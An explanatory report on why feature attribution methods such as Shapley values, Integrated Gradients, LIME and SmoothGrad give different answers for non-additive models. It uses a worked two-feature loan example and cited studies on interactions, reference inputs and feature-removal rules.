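# Why feature attributions are not unique for non-additive models, and what to do when attribution methods disagree

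## Models, features and attributions

A feature attribution is a list of numbers that describes how each input to a model affects one of its outputs. When a bank's software scores a loan application, an attribution might credit 50 points to the applicant's income and 10 to the applicant's low debts. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to compute attributions, and they often produce different numbers for the same model and applicant. Some of the difference is estimation error, but much of it remains when every calculation is exact, because features can act jointly and there is more than one defensible way to divide a joint effect. Some popular methods measure how much the output changes when the inputs change slightly, and don't divide up effects at all.

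Developers use attributions to find faults in models, auditors use them to check what a model relies on, and lenders and doctors use them to explain an output to the people it affects. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) surveyed firms, 118 of which responded, and found that 81% of those already using AI used some explanation method and 64% used Shapley values, one of the methods introduced below. US lenders must by law give refused applicants the reasons and, if they used a credit score, the key factors that hurt it, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*.

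Whether a list of features helps the applicant is a separate question. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) showed 8,860 UK adults a few invented credit decisions, some wrong, and asked them to accept or challenge each one. People who saw an overview of all the data available to the algorithm did better on average than people who saw only which features had mattered, but the overview made them worse at spotting incorrect data.

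### The model and its features

In this report, a model is a function, meaning a fixed rule that takes several quantities, called features, and returns one number. A credit scoring model, for example, might take income, existing debt and years at the current address, and return a score. The function may be a short formula, a few hundred decision trees or a large neural network. The definitions below apply to all of these, though the computation required differs.

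Many models return more than one number. An image classifier, for example, returns a score for every class. An attribution explains exactly one number, so someone has to choose which score to explain. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced the method LIME, explains each class separately. The attributions for "cat" and "dog" on the same photograph therefore need not match.

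Someone also has to decide what counts as one feature. A text classifier may work on long vectors that readers can't interpret, so Ribeiro and colleagues score the presence or absence of whole words instead. For photographs, they score the presence or absence of patches of similar pixels. But scores for separate patches cannot show that a model labels a photograph "retro" because the whole image is sepia-toned.

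The scores can be positive or negative. In the same paper's example of a model that predicts flu, sneezing and headache count towards the prediction and the absence of fatigue counts against it. A second example shows why developers use attributions, which can reveal problems that test accuracy does not. A classifier trained to tell posts about atheism from posts about Christianity was right on 94% of held-out posts. But the attribution for one post gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

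An attribution in this sense concerns a single input. A feature can matter a great deal across a whole dataset and hardly at all for one applicant, or the other way round. An attribution also describes only the model, not how the world works. Sarpong and Commey (2026) stress this distinction in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, noting that most methods support causal conclusions only under assumptions that users rarely state. If income adds 50 points to an applicant's score, a pay rise wouldn't necessarily make that person more likely to repay.

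### Reference inputs, shares and completeness

An attribution is relative to a reference input, which is the input, or set of inputs, with which one compares the input to be explained. Much of the literature calls it the baseline. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) observes that when people blame something on a cause, they implicitly compare what happened with what would have happened without the cause. The reference input represents the situation without the cause. For image models, a common choice is an entirely black image. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) describes the baseline as an uninformative input to which the model assigns a score near zero.

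Loan applications have no obvious baseline like the black picture used for images. An applicant with no income and no debt is unusual, so the average applicant may be a better choice. A toy credit score might start at 300, add 5 points for every £1,000 of income and subtract 2 for every £1,000 of debt. An applicant who earns £40,000 and owes £10,000 then scores 300 + 200 − 20 = 480. If the average applicant earns £30,000 and owes £15,000, the baseline score is 300 + 150 − 30 = 420. The difference to explain is 60 points.

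A share is the part of that difference credited to one feature. The applicant earns 10 thousand more than the reference, and each thousand of income adds 5 points, so income gets +50. The applicant also owes 5 thousand less, and each thousand of debt subtracts 2 points, so debt gets +10. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) gives the same rule for any linear model with independent features, where a feature's share is its weight times the amount by which its value exceeds its average.

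Even in a model this simple, the shares depend on the reference, although the applicant's score stays the same. If the reference is somebody who also earns 40 thousand but owes 15 thousand, income gets 0 because the two people have the same income, and debt still gets 10. If the reference is an applicant with zero for every feature, income gets 200 and debt gets −20.

Completeness requires the shares to add up to the output at the input minus the output at the reference. In the first comparison, 50 + 10 = 480 − 420. Other authors call much the same condition "local accuracy" or "efficiency". Sundararajan and colleagues describe completeness as a sanity check on the accounting, and consider it clearly desirable when the output's numerical value matters, as in a model that estimates insurance premiums from credit data. If the output at the reference is zero, the shares add up to the output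 itself, which makes them easier to interpret.

This requirement is weak, though, because shares of 30 and 30 would also add up to 60, and they would not be sensible for this score. The sensible shares are 50 and 10 because of the model's form, in which income always adds 5 points per thousand, whatever the debt.

### Slopes

A slope is the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes slightly, at or near the input. In the toy score, the slope for income is 5 points per thousand pounds and the slope for debt is −2. For an image classifier, the features are pixels and the output is a class score. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) calls a picture of all the pixels' slopes a sensitivity map.

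People often confuse a feature's slope with its share of the change in output. This does little harm in a linear model, where the slope is the same everywhere and the share is the slope times the feature's distance from the reference. In a nonlinear model, a feature can have a slope of zero and still account for the whole change. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a one-feature model whose output equals its input from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 for larger inputs. If the reference is 0 and the input is 2, the output rises from 0 to 1. The model's only feature must have a share of 1, although its slope at 2 is zero.

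Credit scores could easily behave like this. If extra income stops counting above £50,000, the slope for income is zero for somebody who earns £80,000, but income may still account for most of that person's lead over the average applicant. An applicant needs the slope to find out whether a slightly higher salary would help, and income's share of the lead to find out why they scored better than average. A slope requires no reference input, and a model's slopes need not add up to any particular total.

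### Additive models and interactions

An additive model's output is a sum of terms that each depend on only one feature. The loan score above is additive, and so is the nonlinear model 3·x1 + x2². Going from (0, 0) to (1, 2) raises that model's output by 7, with 3 coming from the first feature and 4 from the second. In an additive model, changing a feature from one value to another has the same effect whatever values the other features take, so once the reference is fixed, each feature has an obvious share of the change in output.

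An interaction is the part of an output change that appears only when several features change together. The simplest case, which Sarpong and Commey use, is the product x1·x2. Starting from (0, 0), raising either feature to 1 on its own leaves the output at 0, while raising both brings it to 1, so the entire change is interaction.

Interactions can be negative, and the same model can have an interaction for one output but not for another. Suppose a model adds 2 to an internal score for each of two features that are present, then converts the total into a probability with the standard logistic curve, which maps 0 to 50%, 2 to about 88% and 4 to about 98%. The model is additive for the score, because both features together add 4, the sum of their separate effects. For the probability, each feature alone adds about 38 percentage points, but both together add about 48 rather than 76, so the interaction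 is about −28 points.

### A running example

The following model has two features and is small enough to work through by hand. It serves as the running example from here on:

f(x1, x2) = x1·x2² − 0.4·x1

The input to explain is (1, 1) and the reference is (0, 0). For a loan story, let x1 be the size of an applicant's existing loan, on a scale from 0 to 1, and x2 the fraction of recent bills that the applicant paid on time. An existing loan counts against somebody who never pays on time and in favour of somebody who always does. Without a loan, the payment record makes no difference. Four values matter most, one for each way of setting the two features to either their reference value or their actual value:

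| x1 | x2 | f(x1, x2) | In the loan story |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | no loan, no bills paid on time |
| 1 | 0 | −0.4 | full loan, no bills paid on time |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | no loan, every bill paid on time |
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | full loan, every bill paid on time |

The output therefore rises by 0.6 between the reference and the input. Changing x1 alone lowers the output by 0.4, and changing x2 alone does nothing. If the model were additive, changing both would lower the output by 0.4. Changing both instead raises it by 0.6, so the interaction is 0.6 − (−0.4) = 1.0, which is larger than the total change. Completeness requires only that the two attributions add up to 0.6, and does not determine how to divide the interaction between the features.

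The slopes are different again. At (1, 1), raising x2 to 1.01 moves the output from 0.6 to 0.6201, a slope of about 2, and raising x1 to 1.01 moves it to 0.606, a slope of 0.6. At the reference, the slope is −0.4 for x1 and zero for x2. A larger loan therefore hurts slightly at the reference and helps at (1, 1), so whether x1 is "good" or "bad" for this applicant depends on the point considered and what it is compared with.

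The running model includes a square because the simpler product x1·x2 treats its two features identically. Sarpong and Commey show that, with a reference of (0, 0), two quite different methods both attribute half of the product's output to each feature.

### Four methods

Lloyd Shapley proposed Shapley values in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among the players in a cooperative game. In a model, a feature's Shapley value is the average change in output when that feature is added, taken over every order in which the features can be introduced one at a time. Lundberg and Lee built this into the SHAP framework, and many people now use the names "Shapley values" and "SHAP" interchangeably.

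Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues designed for neural networks, follows the straight line from the reference to the input. For each feature, it averages the slope of the model's output with respect to that feature along the line, then multiplies the average by the change in the feature's value from the reference to the input.

LIME runs the model on many altered copies of the input, fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original, and reports its coefficients. SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the input and averages the slopes at those copies. Smilkov and colleagues devised it because the raw slopes of an image classifier can vary sharply between pictures that look identical to a person.

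Shapley values and Integrated Gradients both produce shares that satisfy completeness. SmoothGrad produces averaged slopes, in units of output per unit of feature. LIME's coefficients describe a fitted approximation, and their total need not match the output difference.

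## Why interactions leave the shares undetermined

Shapley values and Integrated Gradients both satisfy completeness, but they can give different shares for the same input and reference because completeness is a single equation that fixes only the sum of the shares. In the running model, shares of 0.1 and 0.5 add up to the required 0.6, but so do 0.6 and 0, or 50 and −49.4. With ten features there are ten unknown shares and still only one equation, so one could choose any values for nine of them and set the tenth to make the total right.

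In an additive model, the shares are fully determined if we also require that each feature gets the change in its own term. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) calls this property "linearity" and lists SHAP and Integrated Gradients among the methods that have it. That is why the shares in the earlier example, 3·x1 + x2², were 3 and 4. Rewriting the model doesn't change these shares. If we add 10 to the first term and subtract 10 from the second, these constants are present at both the reference and the input, so they cancel out of the change in each term.

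### The part that belongs to neither feature

The running model, x1·x2² − 0.4·x1, has one term that depends only on x1. That term goes from 0 to −0.4, so x1 should get the −0.4. The other term depends on both features. It goes from 0 to 1, but stays at 0 if only one feature is raised. Because this term belongs to neither feature alone, the rule that worked for additive models doesn't apply to it. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) notes more generally that attributions have a standard definition for linear models but need a new one for nonlinear functions.

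Most real models have no formula that a person could take apart like this, but for two features the split needs only four outputs. *How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) uses these outputs to test for interactions. The loan's effect is −0.4 for somebody who never pays on time and +0.6 for somebody who always does, and the difference, 1.0, is the interaction. The total change of 0.6 is therefore −0.4 from x1 alone, 0 from x2 alone, and +1.0 from the two together.

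The test covers only those four points. The function x1·(1 − x1)·x2 equals 0 at all of them and would pass, although it isn't additive in between. The sign of an interaction is also easy to misread, because it is relative to the separate effects. In an example from Tsang and colleagues, the words "bad" and "awful" have a positive interaction in a model that scores sentiment. Together they still lower the score, but by less than the sum of their separate effects.

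### The possible divisions

Suppose that x1 keeps its −0.4 and x2 keeps its 0. Let λ be the amount of the interaction that goes to x1, so that 1 − λ goes to x2. The shares are then

(−0.4 + λ, 1 − λ)

and they add up to 0.6 whatever λ is. Every complete division that credits the separate effects to their own features has this form. In fact, if λ can be any number at all, every pair that adds up to 0.6 has this form, including 50 and −49.4, which needs a λ of 50.4. The useful restriction is to keep λ between 0 and 1, so that neither feature gets a negative amount of the interaction or more than all of it. This gets rid of the absurd answers but still leaves x1 with anything from −0.4 to 0.6, and x2 with anything from 0 to 1.

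| λ | Share of x1 (loan) | Share of x2 (bills paid on time) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.4 | 1.0 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 |

The share of x1 changes sign at λ = 0.4, and above λ = 0.7, x1 also becomes more important than x2. A lender who used the shares to list the features that hurt this applicant would include the loan at λ = 0.3 and leave it out at λ = 0.5, although the model, the applicant and the reference are the same.

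The two ends of the table come from changing the features one at a time. If x1 changes first, the output falls from 0 to −0.4, and changing x2 then raises it to 0.6, so the shares are (−0.4, 1.0). If x2 changes first, the output stays at 0, and changing x1 then raises it to 0.6, so the shares are (0.6, 0). Both calculations use only actual outputs of the model. Each order assigns the whole interaction to the feature that changes second. We can also average the two orders with any weights, where λ is the weight on the order that changes x2 first.

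Gosiewska and Biecek (2019), in *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, found a reversal of this kind in a random forest trained on real data to predict who survived the sinking of the Titanic. They explained the prediction for a 2-year-old boy in second class, whose chance of survival the model put at 96%. They fixed his features one at a time and averaged the model's predictions over the features not yet fixed. They fixed his sex first both times, which lowered the average prediction by 19 percentage points. When they fixed class next and age last, class received −6.6 points and age +81.2. Reversing the order of those two gave class +26.6 and age +48.0.

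In both orders, age and class together account for 74.6 points. The interaction between them is 81.2 − 26.6 = 54.6 points, most of the total. Travelling in second class therefore counts against the boy if class gets less than about 12% of the interaction, and in his favour if it gets more. Gosiewska and Biecek offer a plausible explanation for each order, and neither is wrong about the model. In one, most second-class passengers were adults, so a child among them had unusually good chances. In the other, many children travelled in third class, so a child in second class was better off than most.

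### More than two features

The same accounting works for any number of features. Let v(S) be the output when the features in the set S have their actual values and all the others have their reference values, and let v(∅) be the output at the reference. The effect of a set, m(S), is the change from the reference when the whole set changes, minus the effects of all the smaller sets inside it. For one, two and three features:

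m(1) = v(1) − v(∅)

m(1,2) = v(1,2) − v(∅) − m(1) − m(2)

m(1,2,3) = v(1,2,3) − v(∅) − m(1) − m(2) − m(3) − m(1,2) − m(1,3) − m(2,3)

The effects of single features are main effects, and the rest are interactions. Together they add up to the total change. Statisticians know this decomposition as a form of functional ANOVA, and game theorists call m(S) the Harsanyi dividend of the set S.

*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that recognises study rooms with the function 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book, where each feature is 1 if the object is in the picture and 0 otherwise. When all three objects are present, the score is 5. The book has a main effect of 3, the three objects have a joint interaction of 2, and the other five effects are zero.

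The choice of reference determines this list of effects. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) proves, under modest assumptions, that there is only one full account of the interactions between continuous features, and it characterises attribution methods by how they distribute those interactions. Changing the reference changes the list. If the running model's reference is (0, 1), meaning somebody with no loan who pays every bill on time, the main effect of x1 is 0.6·x1 and the interaction is x1·(x2² − 1). These add up to the same function as before, but x1's main effect has changed sign, and the interaction at (1, 1) is zero.

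With that reference, the shares are (0.6, 0) and there is nothing left to divide, but only because the comparison is now with somebody who has the same payment record. Sarpong and Commey make the same point with x1·x2, where moving the reference from (0, 0) to (1, 0) gives x2 all the credit. Analysts who use a whole dataset as the reference have a similar problem. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, show that one can move effects freely between a model's main effects and its interactions without changing any prediction. They therefore want analysts to specify the data distribution before interpreting either. When they did this for models trained on several datasets, some of the resulting effects contradicted the original ones.

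Even with the reference fixed, an attribution method still has to turn the list of effects into one number per feature. Deng and colleagues propose three principles for doing this fairly. A feature should get all of its own main effect, an interaction should be shared only among the features that take part in it, and their shares should add up to the whole interaction. Shapley values, Integrated Gradients and the neural-network method DeepLIFT Rescale satisfy all three. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients can still disagree, so the principles aren't enough to determine the shares.

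*Beyond Shapley Values* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier, 2025) describes the whole range of ways to share interactions among features. In its Harsanyi set, every interaction has its own sharing weights, one for each feature that takes part. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. A feature's share is its main effect plus its weighted part of every interaction it belongs to. Any such weights satisfy completeness. The running model has one free weight, λ. A model with three features has five, one for each of the three pairs and two for the triple, and a model with ten features has 4,097.

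The Weber set, which Il Idrissi and colleagues also describe, contains every attribution obtained by changing features one at a time and taking a weighted average over the possible orders. Completeness holds because each step starts where the previous one ended, so the steps in any order add up to the total change. Shapley values belong to both sets. They weight all orders equally, which is equivalent to splitting every interaction equally among its members.

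### Can further requirements pick one division?

The three principles leave more than one possible answer, but some other lists of criteria leave only one. Shapley values are the only division that satisfies a certain short list of axioms, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that other combinations of criteria each single out one method. People can still disagree about which criteria to use. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) uses three axioms for Shapley values and points out that for any two of them, some other division satisfies both but not the third.

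One of the three, additivity, requires each feature's share for a sum of two models to equal the sum of its shares for the separate models. This seems reasonable if the models are additive, but according to the same work, Shapley values are conceptually limited for models that aren't. For example, if a model multiplies several features and the reference is zero, every feature gets an equal share of the output, whatever its value.

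Others would base the split on how the interaction builds up between the reference and the input. The four outputs in the running example would be the same if x2² were plain x2, so a rule that uses only those outputs ignores the square. Belahcen and Mussard (2026), in *Aumann-SHAP*, object to equal splitting for this reason and argue that a feature which activates an interaction early deserves more credit than one which benefits from it later. In their lending example, this moves 7.4% of the total improvement in the score from clearing a poor credit history to having a checking account. Their approach does use more information about the model, but the claim that the enabling feature deserves more credit is still a judgement, and someone could reasonably treat both features as equally necessary.

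Il Idrissi and colleagues think the axioms do little to justify an attribution. They regard completeness as the critical property, and think choosing what v(S) should measure matters more than choosing how to divide it. That ranking is plausible in general, because no division can fix a badly chosen v(S). But the division can also matter a great deal. In the running example, it alone determines whether the loan counts for or against the applicant.

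### Counting none, part or all of an interaction

Some methods avoid having to divide interactions among features by giving up completeness. In *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) sort attribution methods by how much of each interaction they count towards a feature.

A pure effect excludes the interaction. It is the change in output when one feature moves from its reference value to its input value while the others stay at the reference. In the running model, the pure effects are −0.4 for the loan and 0 for the payment record. A full effect is the drop in output when one feature of the input is returned to its reference value, so it includes the whole interaction. Removing the loan takes the output from 0.6 to 0, a full effect of 0.6, and removing the payment record takes it from 0.6 to −0.4, a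 full effect of 1.0. Occlusion measures full effects by blanking out one part of an image and recording the drop in a class score. The Shapley value, which includes part of the interaction, is called a partial effect by Fumagalli and colleagues.

Neither the pure nor the full effects add up to 0.6. The pure effects add up to −0.4, which is too low by exactly the interaction. The full effects add up to 1.6, which is too high by the same amount because they count the interaction once for each feature. The error can be larger with more features, since full effects count an interaction among five words five times. *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (Tan, Hooker and colleagues, 2018) says that pure effects undercount a feature's impact and full effects overcount it.

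Each number still correctly answers a narrower question. If a customer with a perfect payment record wants to know how much the loan adds to the score, the answer is 0.6. But the loan's 0.6 and the payment record's 1.0 add up to more than the total, so it would be a mistake to present them as parts of it.

The differences can be large in practice. Fumagalli and colleagues explained a language model's sentiment score of 0.81, against a baseline of 0.54, for the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The word "but" had a negative pure effect, while its partial and full effects were positive. On its own, the word slightly lowers the score, but it has strong positive interactions with both "bad" and "enjoyable", presumably because it signals a turn from criticism to praise.

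### The gap between two explanations

Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, turn this into a theorem about disagreement. It applies to two explanations that use the same removal rule, meaning that they put the same thing in a feature's place when they treat it as absent. In the running example the removal rule is to use the reference value. If each explanation is pure, partial or full, then for any feature i

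explanation 1 − explanation 2 = the sum of w(S)·m(S)

where the sum runs over all sets S that contain i and at least one other feature. This is Theorem 1 of their work, for explanations of a single prediction.

The proof uses the weights that each kind of explanation gives to interactions. All three kinds give a feature its whole main effect, then add each of its interactions with a weight of 0 if the explanation is pure, 1 divided by the number of features in the interaction if it is partial, and 1 if it is full. Subtracting one explanation from another cancels the main effect and leaves each interaction multiplied by w(S), the difference between the two weights. In the theorem as stated, w(S) is never negative, which is true if explanation 1 counts more of each interaction than explanation 2. If it counts less, the weights are negative.

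For the book in the study room, the pure effect is 3, the partial effect is 3 + 2/3 and the full effect is 5. The full and partial effects differ by 4/3, which is the interaction, 2, multiplied by the difference in weights, 1 − 1/3. The same subtraction gives the gap between any two members of the Harsanyi set. In the running model, changing λ by 0.2 raises one feature's share by 0.2 and lowers the other's by the same amount.

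Absent features can also be replaced with random draws from the data instead of a single reference value. Herbinger and colleagues do this with the model 3·x1·x2 + x3 + 2·x4, where x2 is equally likely to be 1 or −1 and x1 averages zero. For an input with x1 = 1 and x2 = 1, the pure effect of x1 is 0, because the product averages zero over the random draws of x2. The full effect is 3. The interaction between x1 and x2 accounts for the whole difference, so a reader who saw only the pure effect would conclude that x1 was irrelevant.

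The theorem implies that a feature that takes part in no interactions has equal pure, partial and full effects. Equal effects do not rule out interactions, however, because positive and negative interactions can cancel. In the model x1·x2·(1 − x3), going from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1) produces an interaction of +1 between x1 and x2 and one of −1 among all three features. The pure and full effects of x1 are both 0, while its partial effect is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. Disagreement between two explanations is therefore stronger evidence of an interaction than agreement is of an additive model.

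Disagreement between methods is evidence of an interaction only under the theorem's conditions. If the methods remove features by different rules, correlated features can make their attributions differ even when the model has no interactions. The theorem also doesn't cover LIME, which, according to Fumagalli and colleagues, doesn't fit fully into their classification.

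## Choosing the question, the reference input and the way features are removed

Analysts can disagree before they pick a method. One may want slopes while another wants shares, or both may want shares but compare the applicant with different people. When features are correlated, analysts also have to decide what should replace an absent feature, and this choice can make attributions ambiguous even for an additive model.

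### Slope or share

Suppose that a classifier's confidence that a photograph shows a dog depends only on the photograph's brightness, x, which runs from 0 for a black image to 1 for the original:

f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x)

The confidence is 0 for the black image and about 0.993 for the original. Brightness is the only feature, so it accounts for the whole increase. The slope of the confidence is 5e^(−5x), which is 5 at the black image and about 0.034 at the original.

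The slope is so small because the output has levelled off, which *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) calls saturation. The first fifth of the increase in brightness brings the confidence to 0.63, while the last fifth adds about 0.01. Real networks behave similarly. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) gradually brightened photographs from black and recorded the output of Inception V4, a large image classifier. The score for the correct class rose early and then barely changed.

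Both numbers are correct, but they answer different questions. The slope implies that making the photograph 1% darker would lower confidence by about 0.0003, and the share is the drop of 0.993 from blacking it out. Using one number to answer the other question leads to errors. For example, multiplying the slope by the whole distance to black predicts a drop of 0.034, which is about 30 times too small.

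Slopes and shares can rank features differently even without saturation. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) use a linear model of an investor's capital in ten years, 1.05·x1 + 10·x2, where x1 and x2 are the amounts put into two investments. The slopes are 1.05 and 10, so the next pound should go into the second investment. But if the investor has put £20,000 into the first and £500 into the second, the shares relative to investing nothing are £21,000 and £5,000, so most of the capital comes from the first. Ancona and colleagues call slopes "local" attributions and shares "global" ones, although both describe a single input.

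In general, no single list of scores can give both slopes and shares. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves that completeness is incompatible with even a weak requirement that the scores reflect the model's local behaviour, and Bilodeau and colleagues proved that shares need not reveal slopes at all. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) therefore recommends comparing the two kinds of explanation separately. A slope of 0.034 from one method doesn't contradict a share of 0.993 from another, because the two numbers measure different things.

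A slope suits a question about a small change, as with the applicant's salary, including whether a small measurement error could alter the output. For a large change to one feature, it is safer to make the change and run the model. In the running example, the slope for x2 at (1, 1) is 2, but reducing x2 to 0 lowers the output by only 1.0.

A feature's share per unit of distance approaches the slope as the reference gets closer to the input. If the reference photograph has a brightness of 0.9, the share is 0.0044 over a distance of 0.1, or 0.044 per unit, already near the slope. In *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues apply this idea to SHAP by replacing absent features with values from inputs near the one explained. Their example is a model that returns 2·x2² if x1 is positive and −x2² otherwise. With replacements from the whole population,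 x1 gets the same share however far it is from the switch at zero. With nearby replacements, its share depends on that distance, and far from zero x1 has no local effect.

### What to compare the input with

A share answers a question of the form "why did this input score higher than that one?", and the reference completes the question. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial order*, phrase it for a set of references: why is the output so high or low compared with the average prediction on that set? The running model gives quite different answers for two sensible references:

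| Reference | Output there | Difference to explain | Share of x1 (loan) | Share of x2 (bills paid on time) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1): no loan, pays every bill on time | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| (1, 0): full loan, pays no bills on time | −0.4 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Average over both | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Neither the reference (0, 1), used earlier, nor (1, 0) leaves any interaction to divide. Anyone who accepts completeness and gives nothing to an unchanged feature must therefore accept these shares. The shares still lead to contradictory conclusions about which feature matters, and the average of 0.3 and 0.5 matches neither comparison.

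In a non-additive model, comparing an applicant with one average reference is also a different question from comparing them with several references and averaging the shares. The average of the two people above is (0.5, 0.5), where the model's output is −0.075. The difference to explain is then 0.675 instead of 0.8, and there is an interaction to divide because both features again differ from the reference.

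Software often uses zeros as the default reference input because they are simple. For many networks they also give an output near zero, which makes the shares easier to interpret. But zero can be a meaningful value of a feature. Sturmfels and colleagues imagine a medical model that uses blood sugar as a feature, and a patient whose blood sugar is 0, which would be fatal. With a reference of zeros, blood sugar gets a share of zero because it equals its reference value. For the same reason, the black parts of a killer whale cannot get any credit when the reference is a black image. A reference of any other single colour causes the same problem for objects of that colour.

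The mean is a more typical value, but it may not resemble any real input. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) raises this problem for weather and climate models, where the mean state may never occur and no state is obviously neutral. It suggests using the average for the same day of the year, a reference forecast or another run from the same set of simulations, depending on the purpose. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025), which studies pathology slides, also found that the dataset mean tends to favour the most common class.

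Blurring a photograph removes its detail and keeps its broad layout, which fits most people's idea of missing information. According to Sturmfels and colleagues, using the blurred image as the reference favours fine detail, because a pixel that resembles its neighbours hardly changes when blurred. They also consider random noise and the valid image furthest from the original. The furthest image differs from the original at every pixel but carries a lot of information about it. Noise can match some pixels by chance, and averaging over many noise images reduces the effect of these matches.

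Another option is to use many samples from the training data as references and average the results. With Integrated Gradients, this method is called expected gradients. The references are real inputs, and no single colour gets ignored. However, the average takes more computation to converge, and someone still has to choose the samples. A lender explaining a refusal could reasonably compare the applicant only with approved applicants, since the applicant presumably wants to know what they had that he or she lacked.

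Experiments haven't identified a best reference. Sturmfels and colleagues ranked the pixels of 1,000 correctly classified photographs using each reference, then replaced the top-ranked pixels and measured how fast the score fell. Training samples and uniform noise did better than most of the others. Blur did equally well when the test replaced pixels with blurred ones, which suggests that a reference can do better when the test resembles it. When the researchers instead replaced a box around the centre of each attribution, all the references did about equally well, and only slightly better than random noise.

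The best reference also depends on the method. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compares three references on 500 ImageNet photographs, using a score where higher is better. Integrated Gradients scored 0.156 with zeros, 0.272 with the mean and 0.304 with a blurred copy. The variant Guided Integrated Gradients did best with the mean, and the paper's new method did best with zeros. If a comparison uses a black reference for every method, its results therefore partly reflect how well each method works with that reference.

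Knowledge of the subject can help more than a general rule. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, studied recordings of pressure in the oesophagus, where disease can show up as an absence of the normal pressure. The diseased regions then have low values, a reference of zeros has low values too, and the attribution vanishes where a doctor would look first. Geiger and colleagues argue that the reference should be a plausible healthy recording that otherwise resembles the patient's. They generated such references with two kinds of neural network and measured how much of the attribution fell outside the regions marked as diseased:

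| Reference | Oesophagus recordings | Chest X-rays | Brain scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 85% | 92% | 65% |
| One random healthy sample | 83% | 94% | 75% |
| Generated healthy version of the patient's image | 72–75% | 85–88% | 60–61% |

The generated references did best, but most of the attribution still fell outside the marked regions. Some of that may be correct because, as Geiger and colleagues acknowledge, the classifier may use information from elsewhere in the image. The scores measure agreement with the marked regions, which isn't quite the same as accuracy about the model. Random healthy samples did poorly, although *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* recommends something close to them for pathology, taking reference patches for tumour slides from slides without tumours. A healthy person's chest differs from the patient's in many ways unrelated to the disease, and those differences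 also receive attribution.

### What replaces an absent feature

Most models can't run with a feature missing, so something has to take its place. Suppose that an analyst wants to remove the income of an applicant who is a surgeon. The removal rule could insert a fixed value, such as zero or the average income. It could draw incomes at random from the whole dataset, whatever the applicant's other features, or draw them only from people whose other features match, in this case surgeons. For a set S of features that keep their actual values, the model's output v(S) is then

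- fixed value: f(x_S, r), where r holds the reference values of the absent features
- independent draws: the average of f(x_S, X), where X holds random values of the absent features
- fitting draws: the same average, but only over values of X that go with x_S

Much of the literature calls independent draws "marginal", "interventional" or "off-manifold", and fitting draws "conditional", "observational" or "on-manifold". Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree only when the features are independent.

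A simple example shows the difference. Suppose the feature x2 is an exact copy of x1 in the data, such as the same income recorded in two columns, but the model is f = x1 and never uses x2. Both features have a mean of 0, and the input is (1, 1).

| Features kept | Output with independent draws | Output with fitting draws |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| x1 only | 1 | 1 |
| x2 only | 0 | 1 |
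| Both | 1 | 1 |

The rules differ only in the third row. With independent draws, the value drawn for x1 doesn't depend on x2, so the average output stays at 0. This gives x1 an effect of 1 and x2 an effect of 0, with no interaction, so the shares are (1, 0). With fitting draws, x1 must be 1 when x2 = 1, so the average output rises to 1. Each feature then has an effect of 1 on its own, and the interaction is −1 because the second copy adds nothing to the first. Splitting that interaction equally gives shares of (½, ½).

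The model has no interaction, so the removal rule must have created this one. Shares are only as well determined as v(S), which may not be additive even when the model's formula is. Features that are correlated but not exact copies have the same kind of effect. Herbinger and colleagues show this with the x4 term of their model 3·x1·x2 + x3 + 2·x4. When x4 = 1, its pure effect is 2 with independent draws but about 2.76 with fitting draws, because x3 tends to be high when x4 is high.

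### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend independent draws, using a version of the copy example. They treat the model as a machine whose inputs cause its output. To find out what one input does, you set it to a value and leave the others alone. An applicant's real income may depend on occupation, but you can enter any number in the income field. On this view, fitting draws confuse an input's effect on the output with its statistical dependence on other inputs. Lundberg and Lee had proposed fitting draws as the definition for SHAP and used independent draws as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues think independent draws should have been the definition, and they warn other researchers against "improving" the approximation.

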